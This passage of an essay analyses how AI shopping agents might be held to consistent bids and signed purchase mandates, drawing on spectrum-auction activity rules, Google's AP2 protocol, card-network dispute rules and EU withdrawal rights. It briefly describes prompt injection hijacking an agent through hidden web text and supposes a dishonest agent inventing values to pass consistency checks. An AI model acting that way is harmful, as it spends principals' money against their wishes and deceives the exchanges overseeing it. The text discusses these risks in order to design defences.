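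The methods can be combined to divide the risk tolerably between Paul and Nora. Paul's agent could watch for signs that his price has changed, but it couldn't change the recorded price itself. When it notices a sign, it asks him, and his answer becomes a new dated entry that applies only to later deals. Agreements that Nora made under the old entry still stand. Paul bears the cost of any deals his agent makes after he changes his mind but before he answers, and Nora bears the risk that tomorrow's price will be higher. That division seems fair to me because Paul is the one who can speak up sooner.

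It also matters who keeps the record. A company that earns a fee on each deal would be tempted to discount Ann's asking price, and just as tempted to infer that Paul had become more flexible. Paul would find it hard to prove a particular inference wrong. Attaching evidence to each entry would help, because he could look up the messages behind a lower price and dispute the interpretation. But somebody has to check that the evidence supports the entry. Lu and colleagues checked that the examples they trained their writer on had the right format, but not that the contents were true.

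Signed authorisations can settle some of these disputes by proving what Paul approved and when, but they can't prove that his agent had described Nora's offer correctly.

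## Auctions that require bidders to be consistent

When Paul's agent raises his price, Nora can't tell whether he changed his mind or the agent is bargaining. Governments have a similar problem when they auction radio spectrum licences, which let phone companies use certain frequencies. Some governments refuse bids that contradict a company's earlier ones.

### Why early bids need rules

Spectrum auctions usually run over many rounds because companies are unsure what a licence is worth, and they learn from rising prices and from how much others want. But each company would rather learn from its rivals than reveal its own plans. If every company hid its interest until the last moment, as people often do on eBay, early prices would reveal very little, and the auction would amount to a single round of sealed bids. Auctioneers therefore use activity rules, which limit what a company may bid later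 according to what it bid earlier.

Most activity rules use points. In *Market Design and the Evolution of the Combinatorial Clock Auction*, Ausubel and Baranov (2014) give an example in which a New York licence carries 100 points and a Washington licence 25. A company may not bid on more points than it did in the previous round. This rule is too weak in some ways, because a company that wants New York can "park" its bids on four small licences that total 100 points, then switch to New York at the end. The rule is also too strong, because a company that moves from New York to Washington when New York becomes expensive can't go back if Washington's price soars. In *Revealed Preference and Activity Rules in Dynamic Auctions*, Ausubel and Baranov (2020) find that points work well for identical licences and reasonably well for close substitutes.

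### What two bids reveal

An auctioneer can also compare a company's bids with the prices it faced. Suppose a bidder has a fixed value v for each bundle of licences, and always asks for the bundle with the highest value after subtracting the price. It chooses bundle x1 at prices p1 and bundle x2 at prices p2. Writing p·x for the cost of a bundle, these choices mean:

v(x1) − p1·x1 ≥ v(x2) − p1·x2

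v(x2) − p2·x2 ≥ v(x1) − p2·x1

Adding the two lines cancels the values and leaves only prices and bids, which the auctioneer can see:

(p2 − p1)·(x2 − x1) ≤ 0

A bidder with fixed values never switches from one bundle to another whose price has risen by a larger amount.

Suppose licences A and B both cost 10, and the bidder asks for A. Prices then move to 12 for A and 18 for B, and the bidder switches to B. A's price has risen by 2 and B's by 8, while the bidder wants one fewer of A and one more of B. Multiplying each price change by the change in demand and adding the results gives (2 × −1) + (8 × 1) = 6, which breaks the rule. No fixed values explain both bids, because the first implies that A is worth at least as much as B and the second implies that B is worth at least 6 more than A.

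The bidder may have wanted B from the start and bid on A to keep B's price down. Or it may have valued A at 20 and B at 19, and then learned from its engineers that interference reduces A's value to 12. At the new prices, A would bring no gain and B would bring a gain of 1, so an honest bidder would switch to B. The auctioneer sees the same two bids in either case, and the rule forbids the switch.

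The rule allows some learning. If the engineers had found that A was worth 30, the bidder would have stayed with A and broken no rule. Harsha, Barnhart and colleagues (2009) point out in *Strong Activity Rules for Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* that bidders needn't know their values at the start or keep the same values throughout, as long as a single set of values could explain all their bids. That set doesn't have to be the true one, so a company that invents false values before the auction and sticks to them will pass every test.

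### Checking a chain of bids

The two-round test is a version of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference (WARP). A stricter test, based on the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), checks all of a bidder's choices together, so it can detect an inconsistent series of bids even when every pair looks consistent. In the next table, a bidder wants exactly one of three licences.

| Round | Price of A | Price of B | Price of C | Bid | What the bid implies |
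|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | A | A is worth at least as much as B |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 10 | B | B is worth at least 6 more than C |
| 3 | 19 | 23 | 16 | C | A is worth at most 3 more than C |

Any two of these bids can be honest, but not all three, because the first two imply that A is worth at least 6 more than C and the third implies that it is worth at most 3 more.

Even the weaker rule can now leave the bidder with no permitted bid. Suppose the next prices are 24 for A, 25 for B and 20 for C. Bidding on A would contradict the third bid, bidding on B would contradict the first, and bidding on C would contradict the second, so the bidder has to drop out. Ausubel and Baranov therefore argue that the stricter rule may help bidders, and prove that it always leaves a bidder at least one permitted bid. In this example, it would have blocked the bid on C in round 3, when the bidder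 could still have chosen A.

They also prove that the stricter rule never blocks a truthful bidder, assuming the bidder's values stay the same. If those values change, the permitted bid may be for a licence the company no longer wants. *Rate of Price Discovery in Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (2015) proves that bids pass the strict test if and only if one fixed set of values explains all of them, so any bidder whose change of mind reverses an earlier choice will fail it.

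### What regulators chose

*The Clock-Proxy Auction* (Ausubel, Cramton and Milgrom, 2005) developed the design behind today's combinatorial clock auction. Companies bid on packages of licences, so they don't risk winning only some of the licences they need. Prices rise until demand no longer exceeds supply, and the companies then submit final sealed bids. Winners generally pay less than they bid, because the price depends on what other companies would have paid for the same licences.

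Ausubel and Cramton observe in *Activity Rules for the Combinatorial Clock Auction* that the original proposal limited bids by revealed preference, but governments have mostly relied on points. Ofcom, the British regulator, considered a revealed-preference rule in *Award of available spectrum* (2007). It thought a strict rule was "probably not desirable" where companies might revise their estimates after seeing others bid. It described a relaxed rule that would compare each bid only with the one from the previous round and allow a limited amount of inconsistency. In the case of A and B, a tolerance of 6 would permit the switch, but 5 would not.

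The tolerance would help a company that was hiding its demand as much as one that had learned something, and Ofcom warned that too much tolerance would encourage manipulation. Ofcom preferred points for this auction anyway, partly because companies could explain them more easily to their boards. The relative prices of the main types of licence were also largely fixed, so points were unlikely to distort the bidding much.

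Canada went further in its 2014 auction, which combined points with WARP and raised C$5.27 billion from 302 licences, according to *Data from Canadian 700MHz and 2500MHz spectrum auctions* (2017). For a later auction, ISED, the ministry in charge of spectrum, replaced WARP with GARP, as its *Technical, Policy and Licensing Framework for Spectrum in the 600 MHz Band* (2018) explains. During the rising-price rounds, a company could still bid on any package within its points, and had to pass the consistency test only if it wanted a larger one. So it could switch from A to B without taking the test if both carried the same number of points. This spared many honest companies that had changed their estimates, but it also left some room for parking.

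The companies disagreed about the change. Bell said the stricter rule would prevent useful price discovery, and TELUS said bidders were unfamiliar with it and would find it harder to build software for. Rogers wanted a simpler type of auction but preferred GARP to the other versions. Ecotel, a small company, complained that all the versions were too complex and put small bidders at a disadvantage. ISED offered training, practice auctions and early access to the software that determined winners and prices. It accepted that the new rule would block some bids that the old one allowed, but thought this would mainly stop companies from timing their moves strategically.

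Strict rules can also lead companies to bid less honestly in the final sealed round. If the clock rounds end with every licence sold, a strict rule may guarantee each company the package it last asked for. Its other sealed bids then can't affect what it wins, but they can raise what its rivals pay. Levin and Skrzypacz criticise the auction for asking companies to make decisions that can't affect their own results. Ausubel and Baranov recognise this problem, but they also see an advantage in a result that is hard to overturn, because it gives companies good reason to bid truthfully in the earlier rounds.

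It is hard to predict which effect will be larger. *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* (2025), which analyses a more recent Canadian auction, notes that nobody can feasibly calculate how perfectly rational companies would bid in auctions of this size. Some regulators have preferred simpler designs. Austria used a basic clock auction in 2019, according to RTR's *Auction design options for the award of spectrum* (2022). The regulator still listed the combinatorial version as an option for later sales.

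### Bidders who run out of money

A company can break the rule without changing its mind or hiding anything. Suppose a small licence is worth 14 to it and a large one 30, but it can spend only 20. At prices of 5 and 18, it asks for the large licence because it would gain 12 from that one and only 9 from the small one. The prices then rise to 12 and 21. It would still gain more from the large licence but can't afford it, so it asks for the small one.

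The small licence has gone up by 7 and the large one by 3, so the product is 7 − 3 = 4, and a pure revealed-preference rule rejects the bid. The company has to drop out, even though it would have paid 12 for something worth 14. Canada's mixed rule would allow the bid if the small licence carried fewer points.

Harsha and colleagues designed a rule that accepts any series of bids that fixed values and a fixed budget could explain. They compared it with an ordinary revealed-preference rule in simulations where bidders tried to bid straightforwardly. When budgets were tight, the new rule increased the total value of the outcome by 3.8 per cent and the seller's revenue by 9.4 per cent on average. The gains shrank as budgets grew, and for some patterns of values they were not statistically significant.

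Excluding honest bidders can hurt the seller, but accepting more explanations for inconsistent bids makes it easier to cheat. A rich company could pretend to have run out of money. Harsha and colleagues show that no single rule can admit every honest bidder with a limited budget and also exclude every series of bids that makes no sense for a bidder with no budget limit. They suggest starting with a strict rule and relaxing it as far as necessary, for example to allow for mistakes and learning. Ausubel and Baranov also think an exception for budgets is reasonable.

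### Letting values change

Other auction designs let people report new values as they go. Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, propose one in which people report what they know in every period. A planner then chooses the plan with the highest expected total value, counting later periods at a discount. Each person pays for the loss that their presence causes to everybody else:

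payment = others' loss now + δ × others' expected loss later

As before, δ is the discount factor.

Suppose Nora and Ben both want the only rehearsal room in town, which its owner rents out a year at a time. This year it is worth $1,000 to Nora and $600 to Ben. Next year it will be worth $1,200 to Nora if she keeps her place in an orchestra and $400 if she doesn't, and both are equally likely. It will be worth $600 to Ben next year if he doesn't have it this year, and $900 if he does, because he will have found pupils to teach there. The discount factor is 0.9.

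The planner gives Nora the room this year. That is worth $1,000 now and an average of $900 next year, when the room goes to whoever values it more, for a total of $1,000 + 0.9 × $900 = $1,810. Giving it to Ben first would bring only $1,545. Without Nora, Ben would get $600 of value this year and $900 next year. With her there, he loses the $600 this year and $300 of next year's value, so she pays $600 + 0.9 × $300 = $870.

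Next year they report again. If Nora has kept her place, she gets the room and pays $600, the room's value to Ben that year. If she has lost it, Ben gets the room and pays $400. Nora has no reason to lie. If she claimed $1,200 when the room was worth $400 to her, she would pay $600 for it, and if she claimed $400 when it was worth $1,200, she would miss a gain of $600.

A revealed-preference rule that treated the two years as rounds of one auction would forbid Nora's choices. She took the room at $870 and then turned it down at $600, so the change in price times the change in quantity is (600 − 870) × (0 − 1) = 270, and the rule doesn't allow a positive product. No fixed value for the room explains both choices, but they make sense if an orchestra's decision changed what the room was worth to her.

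The planner never needs outside money because nobody receives a payment from the scheme, whereas in Krier's truck example, rewarding every household for honesty cost more than the truck could save. The two cases differ because nobody in the rehearsal-room example has to give up a right to the room. If Paul already has a right to quiet, he can refuse to take part and keep it. The guarantee that everyone will want to participate then doesn't apply to him, because it depends on the planner being able to give the evening to Nora if he leaves.

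### When a later self disagrees

The scheme depends on some demanding assumptions. Everyone must know in advance how values might change and how likely each change is. The information each person receives must be independent of everyone else's. People must also have the same discount factor, which rules out households like Iris and Sam's, where differences in patience can overturn a joint plan.

These assumptions fit Nora's orchestra job fairly well but don't fit most of the unstable answers in the kidney experiments. If Paul's enjoyment of quiet really varied from day to day with known odds, the planner could treat each day's answer as new information. But if his price depends on how the agent asks, he has no true value to report.

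The scheme also assumes that each person judges the whole series of years the same way throughout. Bergemann and Välimäki allow people to regret a decision because of something they learn afterwards. Nora may lose her job and wish she had saved the $870. But she already agreed this year that, if that happened, the room would be worth only $400 to her and Ben should have it, so her new report follows her earlier plan.

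Suppose instead that Nora expects to lose her ambition. This year she thinks a second year of practice is worth $1,200 whatever happens, but she knows that next year she will say it is worth $400. The planner needs one figure. If it uses $1,200, next year's Nora has to pay $600 for a room worth $400 to her, and the scheme lets her leave. If it uses $400, the room goes to Ben, and this year's Nora misses out on what she considers a $600 gain. She now has a reason to hide her forecast or look for a lease she can't cancel.

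Reporting honestly was Nora's best choice when her present and future selves wanted the planner to use the same figure. Here they want different figures, so no payment can make an honest report serve both of them. Somebody has to decide which self's preferences the planner should follow, and Bergemann and Välimäki's model provides no way to do that.

### What an exchange for AI agents could use

An exchange where AI agents trade for ordinary people could use revealed preference to flag suspicious bids rather than automatically refuse them. Computers can run the check efficiently, and it also works when prices go down, as *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction* (2023) points out. If an agent switched from A to B in the earlier example, the exchange could hold the bid and ask the agent's principal to confirm it. This might also catch trades like the ones that drained Ann's money.

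The exchange would need to tolerate some inconsistency, because people's choices often vary between options they value about equally. Suppose Paul holds the right to quiet, sells one evening for $11 and later refuses $13 for another. A tolerance of $3 would let this $2 contradiction pass, while a switch from accepting $5 to refusing $40 would prompt a question. The right level is partly a matter of judgement, since each question takes up Paul's time and each cheat who gets through costs other people money.

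An inconsistent bid might also come from the agent rather than the principal. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) models AI agents whose aims, abilities and beliefs are private and can change. The system's designer can respond by restricting what an agent may do as well as by changing its rewards. Similarly, after an unexplained reversal, an exchange could lower the agent's spending limit until its principal replies. This wouldn't show who caused the reversal, but it would limit the damage.

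The dynamic pivot mechanism would be harder to adapt. It could work for a shared resource that nobody owns yet, such as computing time or a loading bay, if the exchange had good data on how demand changes. It wouldn't suit Paul and Nora, because one of them already has a right and nobody knows how likely Paul is to come to like Schubert.

A strict ban on inconsistency would be a poor choice for such a market. Phone companies can hire advisers and attend practice auctions, but most households can't. As with self-assessed prices, the ban would mostly hurt people whose wishes vary. It would also do little to stop a dishonest agent, because software can easily invent a set of values and follow it perfectly. An honest agent that passed on Paul's real answers would be more likely to break the rule.

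A ban is easier to justify within a single short sale, where people have less time to change their minds and a late switch can mislead the other bidders. Even there, the exchange should let people lower their bids when they run out of money. It should also discard the old bids when the sale ends, so that Paul can start the next one at a different price.

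## Signed purchase mandates and the right to withdraw

An exchange can discard old bids when a sale ends, but a shopping agent may search for days or weeks, and the shopper can change her mind while her instruction is still in force. Suppose Clara, who lives in Germany, authorises an agent on Monday to buy her a winter coat for less than €200. On Wednesday she decides that her old coat will last another year. On Thursday the agent finds a coat for €189 and buys it.

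Clara's agent followed her instructions, but she doesn't want the coat it bought. Payment companies are building systems that hold her to what she signed on Monday, while European consumer law lets her undo the purchase. Both matter in practice because agents have begun to buy from real shops. Visa (2026) announced in July that agents were doing so for cardholders at participating merchants across Europe.

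### What Clara signs on Monday

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. Version 0.2, set out in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, is built around mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a person has authorised an agent to buy or pay. The signature shows who approved the record and whether it was later changed.

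Each purchase needs two mandates. The checkout mandate goes to the shop and covers what the agent may buy. The payment mandate goes to the companies that handle the money, such as Clara's digital wallet provider, and covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and from which card.

Both mandates can be open or closed. A closed mandate covers one finished order, such as a particular coat from a particular shop for €189. If Clara is at her phone when the agent is ready to buy, she can check the order and sign the closed mandates herself. On Monday there is no order yet, so she signs open mandates, which contain only limits. When the agent finds a coat on Thursday, it signs the closed mandates itself and sends them with her open ones. Her open mandates name the agent's digital key, so other software can't use them.

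Turning "a coat under €200" into a mandate takes some work. The price is easy to specify because AP2 has a constraint for the maximum amount. But its standard constraint on items lists acceptable products by their identification numbers, so the agent has to find suitable coats first. Clara might approve three coats from two shops, and the mandate would let the agent buy any one of them. The example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* authorises only one model of trainers from one shop, for up to $200, and the agent buys them for $199.

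The agent drafts the mandate and may have misunderstood Clara. AP2 therefore requires her to approve the draft on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs without an AI model, such as a page in her wallet app. This catches a mistake only if she reads the page carefully. Like the short interviews in Anthropic's office market, the signature records what she wanted at one moment.

### How the shop and the wallet check the order

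On Thursday the shop sends the agent a signed description of the order. The agent adds a hash of this description to both closed mandates. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if anyone alters the text. The wallet checks the amount and the payee before it releases the payment details. The shop checks that the coat is one of the three on Clara's list and that the agent is buying only one. The payment processor then confirms that the payment belongs to this order. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

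Fixed code must carry out all these checks, even if the shop uses an AI model to talk to customers. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text, for example on a web page, hijacks an agent, so they treat every AI agent as a potential attacker. If a malicious page fools Clara's agent, the checks still limit the damage to buying the least suitable of three coats for up to €200. This limit is much firmer than an instruction to an AI model, which the model might not follow.

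Constraints can also express some contingent preferences. Clara might want the coat only if the weekend forecast is below freezing. AP2 lets developers add such a constraint if they define its format and exactly how to check it. A shop whose software doesn't recognise the constraint must treat it as unmet, and may then ask Clara to approve the order in person. But no procedure can check a constraint such as "only if I still want it" without asking Clara.

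### Expiry dates and second thoughts

AP2 recommends giving an open mandate the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. The mandate for the trainers lasts one hour. A one-hour limit would have protected Clara too, because the agent could not have bought anything on Thursday.

However, an agent often needs longer. One of AP2's examples is an instruction to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, which might take months. Suppose Clara has a 3 per cent chance each day of losing interest in the coat. After three days, there is a 9 per cent chance that she no longer wants it, and after thirty days the chance is 60 per cent. She could instead sign ten three-day mandates, which would never be far out of date, but she would have to approve each one. Longer mandates require less of her attention but are more likely to remain in force after she stops wanting the coat.

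If Clara remembers the mandate on Wednesday, she will want to cancel it. AP2 recommends, but does not require, that a shopping agent give users a way to manage active mandates, and it defines no procedure for telling shops that a mandate is no longer valid. An honest agent can delete the mandate, but Clara is then relying on the agent to stop using it, even though AP2 is designed on the assumption that agents can't be trusted with spending.

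A safer design would have fixed code control the agent's signing key and block its use once Clara cancels. Her wallet could also withhold the payment details. AP2 allows both arrangements but doesn't require either.

Signing a new mandate doesn't cancel the old one. Suppose Clara decides on Wednesday that she would prefer a raincoat, and signs a second open mandate. AP2 forbids the agent to present a second open mandate until it has received a rejection of the first. This stops the agent from trying another shop while the first shop is still processing the order, which could leave her with two coats. But if the agent hasn't presented either mandate, AP2 leaves the choice between them to the agent's developer, so the agent could still buy the coat she asked for on Monday.

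The ban also depends largely on the agent's own software. Wallets and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't oblige them to.

### What the records prove

The mandates and receipts show that Clara approved three coats on Monday, that her agent bought one of them on Thursday, and that the price was within her limit. These records protect the shop if she falsely claims that she never authorised the purchase. They also protect Clara if the shop charges her €230 or sends a different coat.

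The records don't show what she wanted on Thursday, why the agent chose this coat over the other two, or what she said to it before it drafted the mandate. TinyFish's *Market Pulse*, a newsletter from a company that builds web agents, points out that the dispute system doesn't yet collect this kind of evidence. The missing evidence matters even when nobody has changed their mind. TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* repeats an example from the law firm Goodwin, in which an agent books a flight on the right route, within budget and from an approved seller. But the passenger has only an hour between flights to clear customs and check in their bags again, so the ticket is useless.

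Keeping the whole conversation would help with the flight, though it would reduce the passenger's privacy. It would help less with the coat, because even if Clara had written in her diary on Wednesday that she no longer wanted it, somebody would still have to decide whether to go by what she wanted on Monday or on Wednesday. AP2 doesn't cover dispute procedures, so card companies, banks and courts have to make that decision.

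### What the card networks do with a dispute

Visa first published rules for agent purchases on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Chargeflow, which sells software for handling chargebacks (payments that a bank reverses after the cardholder disputes them), describes the 24 October edition in *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026). Under that edition, agents may use only the criteria the cardholder has set, and their instructions must have an expiry date. Confirmation of the order must remain available for at least 120 days. The cardholder is responsible for anything the agent's provider does.

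On this account, Visa would treat the coat as if Clara had bought it herself. The rules add no new procedure for disputes over agent purchases, so her bank would apply the existing ones. It is less clear what would happen if she had cancelled on Wednesday and the agent had bought the coat anyway. The provider would presumably have broken Visa's rules, and Visa could disqualify it, but that wouldn't refund Clara.

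Mastercard asks for clear evidence of what the user intended and for an agent that others can verify, but Chargeflow found no Mastercard rule on who is liable or how disputes work. American Express has gone further and committed to covering erroneous purchases by registered agents on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. That might help the passenger with the useless flight, but Clara's coat is harder to call an error. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* concludes that, beyond straightforward fraud, the division of liability between shops, banks and agent companies is largely unresolved.

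A cancellation could count under a rule like the one American law applies to debit cards. According to Chargeflow, a consumer who lends someone their card is liable for what that person spends, even beyond the agreed amount, until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer use it. Regulators haven't applied this rule to AI agents. If they did, telling the bank on Wednesday would protect an American Clara, but telling only the agent might not. The rule would be sensible because the bank can block the payment, but few people would think to call their bank about a coat that nobody had bought yet.

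People who miss their chance to cancel a purchase have a reason to claim that something else went wrong. American credit card holders can dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) warns that people who simply dislike what their agent chose may present their complaint as one of these problems. In practice, the shop usually bears the loss, and a shop with too many chargebacks may lose the ability to accept cards. Large shops can use contracts to pass the risk to the company that provides the agent, but small ones seldom have the bargaining power.

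Some companies avoid the problem by asking users to confirm just before payment. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026, it required users to approve every payment with a check such as a face scan. Under that requirement, Clara would have seen the coat on Thursday and declined it. OpenAI plans to add pre-approved purchases but has given no date.

### Fourteen days to change her mind

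Clara lives in the European Union, where consumers who buy from a business online can generally withdraw from the contract within 14 days without giving a reason. She therefore doesn't need to win a dispute about what she wanted on Wednesday or whether the agent chose well. For goods, the 14 days run from delivery, but she can also withdraw on Thursday, before the shop has sent the coat.

The EU has also made this right easier to use by requiring sellers to provide a prominent withdrawal function on their websites and apps. De Smedt's *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts* confirms that the requirement has applied since 19 June 2026. Clara clicks a button marked "withdraw from contract here", enters her name, the order number and an email address, and confirms. The seller must then acknowledge the withdrawal and record the date and time. The National Law Review's *New EU Withdrawal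 Button Requirement* says that sellers can't make her log in first, and that the duty extends to foreign sellers who target EU consumers. According to William Fry's *World Consumer Rights Day (Part 3)*, if she ordered several things, she can withdraw from part of the order and keep the rest.

The seller must offer this function even if the sale took place on someone else's platform, as Mondaq's *EU Withdrawal Buttons Required For Consumer Online Contracts From June 19, 2026* explains. This matters when an agent does the buying, because Clara may never have visited the shop's website. She still has to find out which shop sold her the coat.

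The right to withdraw doesn't cover goods made to the customer's specifications, perishable goods, or sealed hygiene products that the customer has opened. So Clara could return an ordinary coat but not one that the agent had ordered with her initials on the lining. The right also doesn't cover tickets for a leisure event on a fixed date or passenger transport, so it wouldn't apply to the useless flight.

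These exceptions cover some purchases that agents are well suited to make. AP2's other example of an unattended purchase is buying two concert tickets for up to $1,000 as soon as they go on sale. An agent is most useful when tickets sell out in minutes, but the buyer can't withdraw from that purchase. The right also applies only to sales by businesses, so it wouldn't have covered the second-hand goods in Anthropic's market.

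Consumers also lose the right to withdraw from a purchase of digital content, such as a film download, if they ask for immediate access and acknowledge that they will lose the right by doing so. Lewis Silkin's *EU Consumer Law Gets A Trim* (2026) describes a proposal that would free sellers from explaining the right to people who have given it up. This makes sense when consumers tick the box themselves, but less so when an agent ticks it for them, since Clara might never learn that she had the right.

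### What a returned coat costs the shop

Sellers bear most of the cost of returns. If Clara sends the coat back, the shop refunds the price and the standard delivery charge. She pays the return postage unless the shop has agreed to. In Germany the shop also bears the loss if the parcel disappears on its way back. The shop can deduct money from the refund if she did more than try the coat on, but it has to prove how much value the coat lost.

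Suppose each return costs a shop €19.50 and customers send back one parcel in six. Returns would then cost the shop €3.25 per parcel sent, and it would presumably recover much of that through higher prices. Customers who keep everything would help pay for other customers' returns.

The Händlerbund, a German company that advises online shops, wants to narrow the right of withdrawal. etailment's *Sechs Forderungen zum Widerrufsrecht und was der EU-Entwurf davon aufgreift* reports its six demands, which include a period of seven days instead of 14, fixed deductions for wear, and no refund of the original delivery charge. The Händlerbund argues that a week is enough to inspect goods and that a longer period tempts people to use them. This is plausible, but etailment notes that the Händlerbund provides no evidence of how common abuse is. The European Commission's current proposals leave the rules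 for returning physical goods largely unchanged.

Agents could raise or lower the number of returns. An agent that knows Clara's measurements might choose a better fit than she would. But because it can fill in the withdrawal form in a second, it might also buy all three coats and send two back.

### Who is bound by an agent's surprise

Clara had approved the coat, so although it was unwelcome, it wasn't a surprise in the legal sense. Lawyers have paid more attention to agents that do something nobody expected. In 2024 the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracting, which countries may copy into their own law. Unless the parties agree otherwise, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person using the system.

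Under the model law, however, the other side can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If Clara's agent ordered 300 coats, the shop should probably have realised that something was wrong. But the shop would have no reason to suspect a problem with an order for one coat in an ugly colour, so Clara would be bound by it.

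Mandates would make this test easier to apply. A shop that has read Clara's limit of one coat can't plausibly say it thought she wanted 300, but a shop that has checked every constraint has a strong case for relying on the order. The model law wouldn't help with Wednesday's change of mind, because the shop had no way of knowing about it.

The European Law Institute, an association of legal scholars and practitioners, has drafted model rules on digital assistants for consumers. The rules also start from the principle that the assistant's actions count as the consumer's, but they put more weight on control. The consumer can change the assistant's settings, stop a contract before the assistant concludes it, and switch the assistant off. Clara would benefit more from being able to stop the purchase on Wednesday than from arguing on Friday that the assistant's action was unexpected.

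The European Commission included a similar idea in the Digital Fairness Act, which it proposed on 11 November 2026. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that, on first use, a consumer would choose whether to confirm every contract, only some, or none. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026), the criteria for the middle option could include a maximum price and time limits. The consumer could change the setting at any time and would keep their usual rights, including the right to withdraw, whichever setting they chose.

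If Clara had switched to confirming everything on Wednesday, the agent would have had to ask her on Thursday. This comes close to a right to revoke, though she would have to think of changing the setting. The agent would also have to ask her, whatever her setting, if its provider was paid for proposing the coat or had another conflict of interest. That is a good safeguard, since a provider that earns a commission on each sale has little reason to check whether she still wants the coat.

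The European Parliament and the Council still have to approve the proposal. It would leave national law to determine who bears the loss when an agent misreads an instruction, so the answer could vary between the 27 member states.

### Asking first or returning later

Clara's position depends heavily on when she objects.

| When Clara objects | What she can do | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
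| Wednesday, before the purchase | Tell the agent or wallet to stop, if it offers a way | Clara, who has to remember the mandate |
| Thursday, before the shop sends the coat | Withdraw | The shop, which cancels the order |
| Up to 14 days after delivery | Withdraw and return the coat | The shop, apart from return postage and wear |
| Later, or if an exception applies | Resell it, or try a card dispute | Clara, unless the dispute succeeds |

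Stopping the purchase on Wednesday would be cheapest for everyone, but it has the weakest legal and technical support. The agent could make up for this by asking Clara to confirm on Thursday. Suppose 100 people sign mandates like hers, and ten have lost interest by the time their agents find a coat. If the agents buy without asking, the ten returns cost the shops €195, again assuming €19.50 each, and the shoppers pay perhaps €60 in postage. If the agents ask first, these returns don't happen, but five of the other 90 people might miss the message and each lose a €30 discount, or €150 in total.

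On these figures, shoppers are better off if their agents buy without asking for confirmation, because the shops pay for most of the mistakes. People who choose their own agents' settings will therefore probably require fewer confirmations than the shops would like. A shop could require confirmation itself, but it might lose the sale to a competitor that didn't.

One remedy would be to charge for reversals. Lewis Silkin describes a proposal to do this for music and video subscriptions, which would give subscribers a month to cancel instead of 14 days but make them pay for that month. A shop could similarly charge €10 for returning something that an agent had bought under a valid mandate. Current law doesn't allow this. The fee would also deter returns by people whose agents had chosen badly, not just by those who had changed their minds, and it would matter most to the people with the least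 money.

For ordinary goods, a short mandate followed by a right to withdraw seems reasonable. The mandate lets the shop send the coat without wondering whether the order is real, and the right to withdraw lets Clara return it without proving what she wanted. When the law allows no withdrawal, as with flights and concerts, the agent should ask her before it buys unless she has specifically told it not to ask.

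A right to withdraw wouldn't work as well for Nora and Paul. A shop can sell a returned coat to someone else and spread the cost over thousands of customers. If Paul sells Nora an evening of piano practice and changes his mind the next morning, she can't give the evening back. If he could withdraw beforehand, she couldn't plan her week. An expiry date on his agent's mandate would suit them better. Paul could authorise his agent, one week at a time, to sell evenings at $9 each, and any deals it made that week would stand even if he regretted them on Sunday.
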